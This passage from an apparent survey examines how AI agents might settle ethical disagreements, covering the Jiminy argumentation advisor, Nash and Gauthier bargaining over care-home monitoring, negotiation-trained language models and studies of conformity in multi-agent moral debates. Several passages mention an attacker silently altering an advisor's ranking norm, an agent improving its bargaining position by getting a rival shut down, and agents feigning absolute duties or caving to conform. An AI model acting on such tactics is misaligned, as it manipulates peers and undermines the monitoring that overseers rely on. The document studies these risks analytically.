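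Jiminy can explain its recommendation by retracing these steps. If the user asks why the speaker did not protect privacy, Jiminy can answer that the duty to obey the law defeated the duty to protect privacy, and that the user's counterattack failed because the law outranks the user when there is a threat. The user can then see which norm to object to. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which discusses Jiminy in connection with agents that learn from rewards, suggests that argumentation makes decisions easier to explain because it conveys a notion of cause.

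### Who ranks the stakeholders

Many disputes would reach the fourth stage. When agents A and B in the care home disagree only about whether privacy or the family's need to know matters more, their arguments attack each other, and pooling the norms may add nothing. Jiminy then decides the case using its own norm about who outranks whom.

Liao and colleagues assume that these norms are given and say only that their source depends on the field. Their 2019 design ranked values instead of stakeholders, and they expected certification authorities to supply the ranking when they approved a product for sale. The user might be free to set the ranking in a system that could do little damage.

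Even with an agreed ranking of values, whoever chooses the rule for comparing sets of values may decide whether the smart home calls the police. The smart home's ranking put legality first and health last. The case for calling the police promoted legality and health, while the case against promoted responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers, and health. Liao and colleagues compared these two sets by two rules. The first prefers a set that can match every value in the other set with one of its own that ranks at least as high. Under this rule, the case for calling the police wins because it includes legality, which no other value outranks. Under the second rule, a set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other. The two sets then tie because both contain health, the lowest value.

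The 2023 version describes the fourth stage as finding the most competent stakeholder for each dilemma. Choosing by competence suits disputes about expertise, but not disputes about who is entitled to decide.

Stakeholders can dispute a ranking indirectly, by disputing the facts that trigger it. Suppose a Jiminy norm ranks the physician above the resident in an emergency. The physician's avatar classifies the daughter's request as an emergency, and the resident's avatar has a stronger argument that it is routine. The physician's avatar might argue circularly that this is an emergency, so the physician outranks the resident, so the physician's classification prevails. Liao and colleagues prevent this by requiring Jiminy to settle the classifications without using any ranking that follows from them. But if the two classifications are equally strong, both stand, the ranking applies under only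 one of them, and the dilemma may remain.

In the 2023 system, the avatars cannot dispute the ranking norms, because only Jiminy's norms can rank one stakeholder above another. The resident's avatar can argue that there is no emergency, but not that physicians should have no priority in emergencies. The 2019 paper acknowledged that another layer of argument might be needed to settle the ranking of values. That layer would need a way to resolve its own deadlocks, which leads back to the regress that Kennedy found in hierarchies of supervisors. The paper also raised a problem of fairness, since a user who sees the manufacturer's and the law's norms before submitting their own can write norms to exploit them.

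When a dilemma survives all four stages, Jiminy still has to give the machine a recommendation. It could leave the machine free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest collection of extensions that contains no dilemma. Liao and colleagues say they have no definitive answer. In a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues say that designers can specify "ultimate defaults" for such cases, since designers know in advance which situations the system will handle. The researchers do not want to settle everything before deployment, because stakeholders can change during a machine's lifetime and because Jiminy keeps a record of which stakeholder supported which decision.

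### An advisor that nobody watches

Unlike Kennedy's monitors, which watch one another, Jiminy's avatars only supply arguments and do not inspect the program that evaluates them. Jiminy's ranking norms belong to a meta-level above the avatars. Jiminy is therefore an arbiter in the fourth stage. If an attacker reversed the norm that puts the law above the user during a threat, the speaker would protect privacy and stay silent about the danger. Every step of its explanation would still be correct given the altered norm.

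Liao and colleagues do not discuss mutual monitoring, but parts of their design address the same worry. The stakeholders' norms are open to public scrutiny, and the ranking norms are meant to counter any bias that a stakeholder builds into its own norms. Designers can also keep the fourth stage as a last resort. In an author manuscript of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues consider giving users an off switch that would remove every constraint Jiminy places on the machine. The switch would give a person the final say, but only to keep all of Jiminy's constraints or remove them all.

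A network of equal agents could use Jiminy's method without its single advisor. Agents A and B could each run the whole procedure and compare results. Given the same facts, norms and ranking, the graph has only one set of preferred extensions, so a mismatch would show that one of them had made an error or been damaged. Each could then check the other's graph to find the fault. Agents that exchange only verdicts have no such reference for detecting faults.

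But the agents would have to agree on the inputs. Jiminy's stakeholders share one list of brute facts and one vocabulary, while A and B may have seen different files and may hold different ranking norms. The manuscript compares the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which outranks another, but notes that Jiminy has a single system for selecting stakeholders, whereas each country has its own rules for cross-border cases. Mutually reflective agents would be like the countries in this respect. A's rules might assign the decision to the mother and B's to the physician, without either agent having misapplied its own rules.

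The method also covers only situations that someone anticipated. If no stakeholder's norms mention anything in the situation, Jiminy does not treat it as morally sensitive, and the machine follows its ordinary program. An agent that noticed the omission could not raise it within the procedure, though designers can amend the norms afterwards.

### Fixed priorities and changing contexts

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, give reasons to doubt that a designer could avoid disputes about ranking by fixing one order of priorities for all cases. They describe a language model's preferences as a *priority graph*, in which each instruction or value is a point and an arrow runs from one to another if the model ranks the first above the second in a given context. Asimov's laws of robotics form a simple chain, with human safety above obedience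 and obedience above self-protection.

Real preferences may not form a single ranking. Priorities can change with the context, as when a novelist wants a model to put creativity above factual accuracy and a researcher wants the opposite. They can also form a cycle within one context. A model might put safety above privacy, privacy above the family's wishes, and the family's wishes above safety, so no value can come first. Jiminy's fourth stage could have the same problem. It infers from "the law outranks the user" and "the user outranks the manufacturer" that the law outranks the manufacturer, so a norm putting the manufacturer above the law would contradict that conclusion.

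Tang and colleagues argue from examples and report no measurements. Their graph describes a model's preferences, so a cycle may reveal a defect in the model rather than a true moral paradox. The novelist's case does not rule out every fixed order, because "Creativity first in fiction, accuracy first in research" is a fixed rule that specifies the context, and Jiminy's ranking norms have this form. An order without cycles, detailed enough to cover every case, would always produce a decision, but the parties might not have reason to accept it. Tang and colleagues think that many dilemmas are "philosophically irreducible" because people and cultures can reach different valid conclusions. Ethicists dispute this view, but nobody has an order that all the stakeholders accept.

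Rules that depend on context also give the parties a reason to misdescribe that context. Tang and colleagues warn that a false context can lead a model to set aside a safety rule, and suggest that models check such claims against trusted outside sources. Checking would help in the care home if someone falsely reported an emergency, but not if the parties disagreed about what counts as one.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) likewise holds that agents should resolve conflicts between sources of norms situation by situation, because the conflicts arise in particular situations. In its scheme, each of an agent's roles has its own way of balancing values, and a higher-order policy, which the paper likens to practical wisdom, combines them. Two agents may still have different higher-order policies.

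A more basic limitation of argument is that it can only select among existing norms. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) observes that argumentation can resolve a conflict only by admitting one norm or the other, and proposes modifying norms as well. For example, the care home could show the daughter her mother's list of medicines but keep the diagnosis confidential. Jiminy could recommend this compromise only if some stakeholder had already written a norm for it, whereas agents that bargain might reach it themselves.

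## Bargaining over ethics

Two agents that bargain look for terms that each prefers to having no deal, so they do not have to establish which of them is right. Even when their arguments are equally strong, they can agree on a position halfway between their own.

### Ethics by agreement

Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, criticize machine ethics for assuming a single machine. Designers choose a moral theory or a set of approved cases and program or train one agent to follow it. But a care home may use several robots with different roles and moral programming, and cars from competing companies share the same roads. Even if each machine acts morally, the combined effect may be unacceptable. For example, one robot might tell a visitor which clinic a resident attends, and another might mention which foods she now avoids. The visitor could then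 work out a diagnosis that both robots were supposed to keep private.

Nallur and Collier's alternative starts from the philosopher David Hume's view that people learn right and wrong from the approval and disapproval they feel toward conduct. They infer that ethics emerges from interaction and varies between cultures, and they expect it to vary between societies of machines too. One difference from human societies is that machines could bargain over their standards explicitly.

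Nallur and Collier outline a tournament in which agents play a series of different games. It might begin with 100 rounds of the Minority Game, which rewards players for choosing what most others did not, followed by 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. As in other simulations of evolution, successful agents survive and reproduce, and their behaviour can mutate. Nallur and Collier also let agents simulate the consequences of their acts, recognise each other from one game to the next, and propose rules of behaviour that the others accept or reject. A rule that persists through repeated games becomes part of a code of conduct. The code that most agents hold across the tournament counts as the ethics of their society.

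The paper contains no results, because the implementation was unfinished. It also stipulates that an agent never deviates from a code it has accepted, although getting agents to comply is a large part of the problem. Nallur and Collier do give a reason why cooperation might last. Returning favours is a stable strategy if players expect to meet again and can monitor each other with little effort, and mutually reflective agents meet both conditions.

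Nallur and Collier concede that the agents might settle on a stable code that is "not palatable to human beings", and suggest blocking certain rules in advance. The designers would then have to decide which rules are unacceptable, as in the approach that Nallur and Collier criticise. Nallur and Collier also expect several codes to coexist, so agents with different codes could still reach opposite verdicts on the same act.

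They cite the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) for the claim that a social contract can be rational and stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractarianism*, Gauthier wanted to show that morality is rational even for people who care only about their own interests. Such people gain from cooperation, but each is tempted to cheat while the others keep their word. People disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves can trust each other, and so obtain benefits that cheats miss. Moral norms are the terms they would agree on.

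Gauthier also proposed a way to find those terms. Each party measures what it gives up against the most it could have gained:

relative concession = (best outcome − actual outcome) ÷ (best outcome − fallback)

In Gauthier's earlier account, the parties bargain and choose the terms that make the largest relative concession as small as possible. In 2013 he stopped treating the problem as a bargain and described the parties as cooperators who leave no shared benefit unused. His new rule makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which is arithmetically close to the old rule.

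Gauthier's bargainers give up some of their own interests, whereas an ethical agent that argues for a resident's privacy gives up some of the resident's. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that leave both feeling that the world is a better place or that their obligations are better satisfied. Two agents could make such a trade and each meet its own ethical standards, even if the resident whose privacy they traded is unhappy with the result.

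### A bargain over the bedrooms

Suppose agents A and B in the care home have to agree on how to monitor residents' bedrooms at night. A gives most weight to privacy and B to safety. Each scores three policies out of 10 by its own values: an alarm on the door, a motion sensor that detects falls without recording images, and a camera that films only after a fall.

If the talks fail, staff will check every room once an hour. Hourly checks wake the residents and miss many falls, so A and B each score this outcome 2.

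In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the fallback:

(value to A − A's fallback) × (value to B − B's fallback)

An option that leaves either party worse off than the fallback is excluded, because that party would refuse it. The fourth column gives the products when the fallback is hourly checks. The last column uses a different fallback, in which the home keeps its old cameras. These record all night, but nobody watches the footage until morning. A rates this fallback 1 and B rates it 5.

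| Policy | Value to A | Value to B | Product if the fallback is hourly checks | Product if the fallback is the old cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door alarm | 9 | 3 | 7 × 1 = 7 | B refuses |
| Motion sensor | 7 | 6 | 5 × 4 = **20** | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Fall camera | 3 | 9 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 2 × 4 = **8** |

The agents choose the motion sensor when the fallback is hourly checks and the fall camera when it is the old cameras, although neither agent has changed its view of any policy. The fallback can also favour A. If it is a single nightly check by staff, which A scores at 6 and B at 1, the door alarm wins with 3 × 2 = 6, against 1 × 5 = 5 for the sensor.

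Nash's theory also lets the parties mix options, for instance by alternating between them. When the old cameras are the fallback, the best mixture uses the fall camera on about 58 per cent of nights and the motion sensor on the rest. The shift is then less abrupt, but it still favours B. Gauthier's rule selects the same three policies when the agents cannot mix them. With the old cameras as the fallback, B would give up three quarters of its possible gain under the sensor, while A gives up only two thirds under the fall camera.

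Nash's rule has an advantage in ethical disputes because it needs no exchange rate between privacy and safety. If the agents added their scores, the motion sensor would win with 13 points, against 12 for each of the others. But if B had scored the policies out of 100 and A out of 10, the totals would be 39, 67 and 93, and the fall camera would win. Under Nash's rule, this change of scale multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. Philosophers have also applied bargaining theory to conflicts within one agent. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) treat an agent that is unsure which moral theory to follow as if it were made up of bargaining parts, each committed to a different theory.

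### Threats and absolute duties

In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) asks how to assess agreements that end a conflict but are lopsided or compromise the parties' moral principles, and admits having no solution. Both problems arise in the bedrooms.

B got the fall camera because the old cameras were already on the walls, but their being there doesn't show that filming residents is right. The political philosopher John Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's requirement that a fair agreement eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Each agent also has a reason to improve its fallback before bargaining starts. In a network where agents can report each other as faulty, an agent that could get its opponent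 shut down would have a very strong fallback.

Gauthier tried to prevent this by restricting the starting point. Under his version of the "Lockean proviso", named after John Locke, no party may start from a position it gained by making others worse off. If the old cameras harmed the residents, B could not use them as a fallback. But A and B disagree about whether the cameras did harm, because B thinks the recordings protect people. According to the encyclopedia entry, if the parties need moral norms to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement contributes, but without such norms the strongest party may simply get its way.

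*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* has the parties choose the highest possible fallbacks and treat them as rights, which equalises their bargaining power. A would presumably propose a right not to be filmed in bed, and B a right to prompt help after a fall. The agents would then have to settle how far each right extends, which is close to the original dispute.

Absolute duties raise a different problem, because under Nash's formula a large enough gain can compensate for any loss. Suppose A holds that filming a resident in her bedroom is wrong whatever the benefits. No score out of 10 can express this, so A would have to refuse the fall camera outright, even though the fallback is the old cameras. The motion sensor is then the only policy both agents accept, since B prefers it to the old cameras by 6 to 5. A therefore does better by being inflexible than it did by bargaining, and an agent with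 ordinary preferences could gain by pretending that they are absolute.

If B also has an absolute duty, such as making sure staff can see a resident who has fallen, no policy is acceptable to both. The fallback then takes effect, even if it violates both duties.

### Negotiating while the system runs

One response is to limit what agents may bargain over. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) does this using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of laws, regulations and safety requirements, which a system must always obey. Soft ethics concerns the choices that remain within those limits, where several acts may be defensible.

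Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but the drone has to balance the quality of its data against the disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby. The right balance may change with the season, the location or public opinion. They therefore want systems to treat ethical preferences as *runtime requirements*, collecting, monitoring and revising them during operation. Designers would specify how the system learns these preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law, and leave "empty slots" for the preferences. When people's preferences conflict, the system would negotiate among them.

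The paper sets out ten research questions but proposes no concrete mechanism. The questions include which strategies suit values that have no common measure, and how a system can update its ethical requirements without letting people manipulate it. Autili and colleagues also want negotiation to keep values such as privacy and fairness separate, but they do not say how it would then reach a result. Nash's formula, by contrast, needs a single score from each party for every policy. They recognise that the process raises ethical questions, such as who takes part and how to represent people who are affected but absent. A and B also face the question of representation, because the residents take no part in their negotiation.

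Classifying values as hard or soft ethics can settle a dispute before anyone negotiates. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists safety among the non-negotiable constraints and privacy among the values open to trade-offs. A network that adopted this list would have sided with B against A. In the paper's approach, people arbitrate conflicts that a system cannot resolve itself.

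Some of the same researchers had already built a negotiating system, described in *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025). It gave robots the ethical preferences of the people they served and had pairs of robots negotiate when both needed the same resource, such as an elevator. The robots agreed in more than 73 per cent of the scenarios, in 0.67 seconds on average. In the rest, up to about a quarter, they needed another way to settle who went first.

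A follow-up study, *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a negotiation can work without favoring the side with the stronger fallback. One robot negotiates internally on behalf of two users. It is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for directions to a pharmacy. Each user has ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority various conditions deserve, regardless of who has them. For each user, the robot reveals that user's conditions to the other side one at a time. A side gives way if, by its own user's ranking, the other user's revealed conditions score higher than all of its own user's conditions.

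Alice ranks Bob's old age at 2, her small child at 4 and her urgency at 3, so by her values his claim loses by 2 to 7. Bob ranks old age at 4 and a small child at 5, so by his own values Alice's child alone outweighs his claim. He therefore gives way, and the robot continues with Alice.

In all 90 test cases, the outcomes matched those that Reichert and colleagues worked out by hand from the same profiles of ten invented users. The test shows that the program follows its rule, but it doesn't show that people would accept the results. Users could also gain by inventing an emergency. The robot verifies some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but the design mostly relies on users being honest. If neither side gives way, the robot applies a default such as first come, first served.

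This procedure would not settle the dispute between A and B. Alice and Bob both rank her need as greater, but A and B each judge the other's favourite policy to be worse by its own values.

### Training models to agree

Researchers can train language models to negotiate. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. They used another model to generate 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from allocating a hospital's last ventilator to dealing with a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. They also generated 25 pairs of opposing personas, in which one might prize speed and the other perfection. Not every pair concerned ethics, since one disagreed over whether to write a formal memo or a casual conversation.

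The two copies had up to seven rounds to agree. After each round, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had settled on a single, concrete plan. If they had, the model in training wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency". This objective combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, and comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. The researchers ran eight negotiations for each dilemma, and the training reinforced the dialogue in those that scored above the average of the eight.

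Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the resulting model with the original and with a version they had trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. GPT-5.2, a newer model, judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a win counted only if GPT-5.2 preferred the same answer both times. The table shows how often the first model won when the models sampled their words at random, as chatbots usually do.

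| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency, conflict tasks | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Negotiation-trained vs trained alone | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |
| Trained alone vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |

Training the model alone made it better at Collective Agency but worse at resolving conflicts, while training it through negotiation improved both. Agreement rose during training from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The advantage over the original model in resolving conflicts was less certain when the models always chose the most likely word, at 57.1 per cent with a standard deviation of almost ten points across three runs.

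All these results depend on language models' judgements of what counts as an agreement and which solution is better. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that the judges' assumptions and biases may affect the outcome, and that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They did not measure how well the solutions served each persona, and they recommend human evaluation.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues checked the judges by having GPT-5.2 rescore 100 successful negotiations that GPT-4o-mini had scored. The two models gave the same score in only 28 of them, and their scores were weakly correlated (0.24). Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that training needs only the right ranking, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-4o-mini gave 80 of the 100 negotiations a 4 or a 5, and GPT-5.2's averages for those two groups were 3.42 and 3.58. A difference that small is little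 help in telling which of two particular negotiations was better, and the training relies on such comparisons.

In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other seeks justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model recommended guiding the client toward voluntary disclosure, and GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous process. GPT-5.2 criticised the original answer for promising to ensure that the prisoner would be cleared, although the trained model made the same promise. Voluntary disclosure satisfies both personas only if the client cooperates. If the client refuses, the therapist still has to break one of the two duties.

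Such a refusal to compromise earns zero reward, whatever the reason for it. In Nash's terms, the researchers set both agents' fallback to the lowest possible score, so an agent gains nothing by holding out for a duty it considers absolute. They instruct GPT-4o-mini to reject an agreement if one side gave in unwillingly, but it receives only the latest exchange, and a model could learn to give in politely. Anantaprayoon and colleagues intend such models to support human decisions, not replace them. In a network of agents that monitor each other, the same training could make agents less willing to maintain an objection when they are right.

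## Language models debating everyday moral disputes

Language models often concede moral arguments even when nobody has trained them to reach agreement. They have no written list of moral rules like Robin Hood's and no ranking of stakeholders like Jiminy's, so researchers must infer their ethics from their verdicts and from what makes them change those verdicts.

### A thousand disputes from Reddit

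Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The five possible verdicts are that the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information to tell. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, the researchers chose the 1,000 that had most divided human commenters. The three main debaters were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each of which has since had several successors.

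In the simultaneous format, two models judge a post without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, each reads the other's verdict and explanation and answers again, for up to four rounds. The models are instructed to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to switch to an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

| Pair | Never agreed | How often each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
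| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed at once on 66 per cent of the posts, and the other two pairs on about half. By the last round, each pair had agreed on between 83 and 91 per cent. In debates with GPT-4.1, however, the other model was almost always the one that changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its own in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. It blamed only the other party in about 80 per cent of its first verdicts, compared with about 55 per cent for Claude, and its debates mostly ended in verdicts close to its first ones. In a network of such agents, the one that reconsiders least would have the most influence on the group's ethics. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 was stubborn or right, because the posts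 have no agreed answers.

### Speaking in turn

In the turn-taking format, the second model reads the first model's verdict before giving its own, and this reversed GPT-4.1's behaviour. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in nearly 90 per cent of debates, so those debates ended in the first round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40 per cent ended in the first round, fewer than when neither model could see the other's answer. Gemini also gave the same verdict as whichever model spoke before it about 90 per cent of the time.

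Sachdeva and van Nuenen statistically separate *inertia*, a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, from *conformity*, its tendency to choose verdicts that other models have given. They measure each by how much it multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict. If GPT-4.1 had given a verdict in the previous round, the odds that it would repeat it were 8.3 times higher, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. If another model had just given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it were 9.2 times higher, enough to turn a 10 per cent chance into about 51 per cent. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini, while Claude was hardly affected. Of the three, GPT-4.1 was therefore the most influenced by other models before it had given a verdict and the most inclined to keep its verdict afterwards.

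Models differ in how much they defer to the first speaker. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, held on to its own verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 but was less likely to choose a verdict that another model had just given.

Swapping the speaking order changes neither the events in the post nor the arguments each model could make, so when the swap changes the verdict, something other than the merits of the case must have helped decide it. The persuasiveness of Claude's opening explanation alone does not seem to explain GPT-4.1's agreement, because GPT-4.1 also read Claude's explanations in the simultaneous format whenever the two disagreed, and it hardly ever changed its verdict. The main difference was whether GPT-4.1 had already given a verdict of its own. Under the jury theorem, a majority is informative because its members contribute independent evidence, and a second speaker that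 mostly repeats the first adds little.

A designer could run every debate in both speaking orders and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. Agents A and B in the care home would fail this test if they condemned the front desk whenever B spoke first and cleared it whenever A spoke first. Passing would rule out speaking order as the reason they agreed, but the verdict could still be wrong.

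*When Order Matters* (2026) found a similar advantage for the first speaker in debates that researchers could score for accuracy. A group of one strong model and two weak ones was more accurate when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last. A designer could therefore improve a group's answers by choosing the speaking order, but only if the designer already knows which agent judges best, which may be part of the disagreement in a moral dispute.

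The instructions also affected how the debates ended. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent between Claude and GPT-4.1, but rose slightly between Claude and Gemini. GPT-4.1 was still less flexible than the other two. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent, every pair failed to agree more often.

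The prospect of a debate seems to have been enough to change Gemini's verdicts. When it judged the posts on its own, Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27 per cent of them. With the debate instructions, it did so in about 51 per cent of its first-round verdicts, before it had read anything from its opponent. The cause is uncertain because the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the required answer format.

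### The trip to Disneyland

Sachdeva and van Nuenen print one three-way debate in full. A 28-year-old British man writes that his girlfriend, also 28, wants them to visit Disneyland in Florida and calls it a dealbreaker. He does not want to go, or to spend the money he has saved for moving house. He adds that nobody old enough to buy an energy drink should be seen at Disneyland without children. Gemini responded first in each round, then Claude, then GPT-4.1.

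In the first round, Gemini blamed the girlfriend for trying to force an expensive holiday on her boyfriend. Claude judged that neither was at fault, because the two just wanted different things, and GPT-4.1 agreed. In the second round, Gemini kept its verdict and argued that she was holding the relationship hostage. The other two answered that she was being open about her priorities. Gemini then blamed both partners, arguing that the boyfriend could have looked for a compromise. Claude replied that people cannot always compromise on fundamental values, and GPT-4.1 replied that incompatibility is not a fault. In the fourth round, Gemini agreed that neither partner was at fault.

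Gemini may have been persuaded, since the models gave relevant reasons and responded to each other's points, or it may have given way because it was outnumbered. The exchange would look much the same in either case. No new facts came up, and Gemini dropped its complaint about the missing compromise one round after raising it, without explaining why the complaint was wrong.

The models also overlooked some evidence. Claude claimed in the third round that the man was not belittling his girlfriend's interests. His remark about adults at Disneyland suggests that he was, since she has been there twice and wants to go again. None of the twelve messages mentions the remark, and none of the three agents corrected the claim, although they were reading each other's arguments.

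Across the simultaneous debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model to label the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30 to 60 per cent when they moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. Shared values might have produced the agreement, but the overlap would also rise if a model switched only to conform. A model that switches has to justify its new verdict, and the obvious justification is the one its opponent has just given.

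### Whether a model has a position to defend

Models may sometimes change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with exam questions that have known answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered each question separately. When the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each one to reconsider without showing it the others' answers, and 37 per cent of the answers changed. In a parallel test, each copy saw the others' answers without their reasons. Of the answers that had stayed the same after reconsideration in the first test, 29 per cent changed to another copy's answer in this one. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

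The majority was right on 77.35 per cent of the 4,900 questions after the copies had read each other's full reasoning, and exactly as often after they had reconsidered alone. The Reddit debates had no comparison with models reconsidering alone, so some of the changes in them may be mere wavering. The debates also had no answer key to distinguish corrections from new errors.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured wavering on 2,939 posts from the same forum. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 per cent of them. In that sense its position is stable. But when the researchers retold the stories from a different point of view and kept the conflict the same, 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed across four models. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent. Models that reason at length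 before answering were only a little steadier, with 19.4 per cent of verdicts changing when the format of the task changed. The verdict that nobody is at fault, on which the Disneyland debate ended, was the most fragile.

Two agents could therefore disagree because they had read differently worded accounts of the same events. In the care home, A might read the log entry worded as the daughter's complaint, while B reads it worded as the desk's report. Before concluding that the agents disagree about norms, a designer could give each one several versions of the entry and check whether its verdict stays the same.

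*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) examines whether a model can apply a single ethical theory consistently. The researchers wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts that suggested duty-based reasoning, three that suggested utilitarian reasoning and three that appealed to virtues. Three fairly small open models answered all 36 prompts. The researchers used AI agents and human annotators to translate the answers into logical formulas, then compared each pair of answers that shared a model, scenario and theory. Of the 108 pairs, 19 contained contradictions, or about 18 per cent. They report a maximum of 78 per cent, which comes from the worst combination of scenario and theory, where seven of nine pairs conflicted.

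The worst combination concerned a woman with late-stage dementia who wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Llama 3.1 received two prompts asking whether this was morally correct. One described the lie as breaking a universal duty, and the other described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above protecting a vulnerable person. Llama 3.1 replied both times that the lie could be compassionate, adding that the matter depended on motives and consequences in the first answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as inconsistent because the first describes what the decision depends on and the second states an obligation.

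Most readers would probably find the two answers compatible. They are better evidence that the model avoided taking a firm position than that it contradicted itself. A debater without a firm position can agree with almost anyone, so its agreement means little.

Discussion can also change the judgments of models that start with the same values. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of the same model discuss classic dilemmas for six rounds. When saving several people required directly harming one, such as by pushing someone to their death, the copies rated the harm as more acceptable than a single copy did. All six models tested showed this shift, though GPT-4.1 showed it clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. The shift is an improvement only if the utilitarian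 answer is right, and agreement among the copies is not evidence that it is.

### Facts lost on the way to agreement

Agents can also lose the facts of a case while they discuss it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 710 disputed posts from "Am I the Asshole" and 1,044 news stories about contested issues. For each, GPT-5 split the background into short factual statements and marked those that could affect the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the author wrong?" Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, wrote an opening statement, and revised it over three rounds after reading other agents' statements.

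After each round, GPT-5 listed the facts that each statement still contained. Wan and colleagues count a fact as surviving if at least one agent still mentions it. They measure disagreement by *entropy*, which is highest when the agents split evenly between yes and no and zero when they all give the same answer. With GPT-4.1, entropy fell from round to round, and all three models tested lost facts. The table shows how many of the important facts were left after three rounds when every agent could read all the other agents' statements.

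| Model | Moral disputes | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their statements about news stories three times without reading anyone else's, they lost about 19 per cent of the important facts, compared with 68 per cent in discussion. GPT-4.1 may have done worse than the other models partly because it writes more briefly. It used about 87 words on average to describe news articles, while the others used more than 130.

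In one of the moral disputes, a woman has booked a trip abroad with her boyfriend, whose passport has expired. She has reminded him repeatedly and now plans to say nothing and travel alone if he does not renew it in time. One agent began by judging that she was wrong. It mentioned that the couple had been together for over a year and that the passport had expired in May 2018. Three rounds later it had moved close to the majority view that her choice was not wrong, though it still slightly preferred one last warning. Its final statement did not mention the passport.

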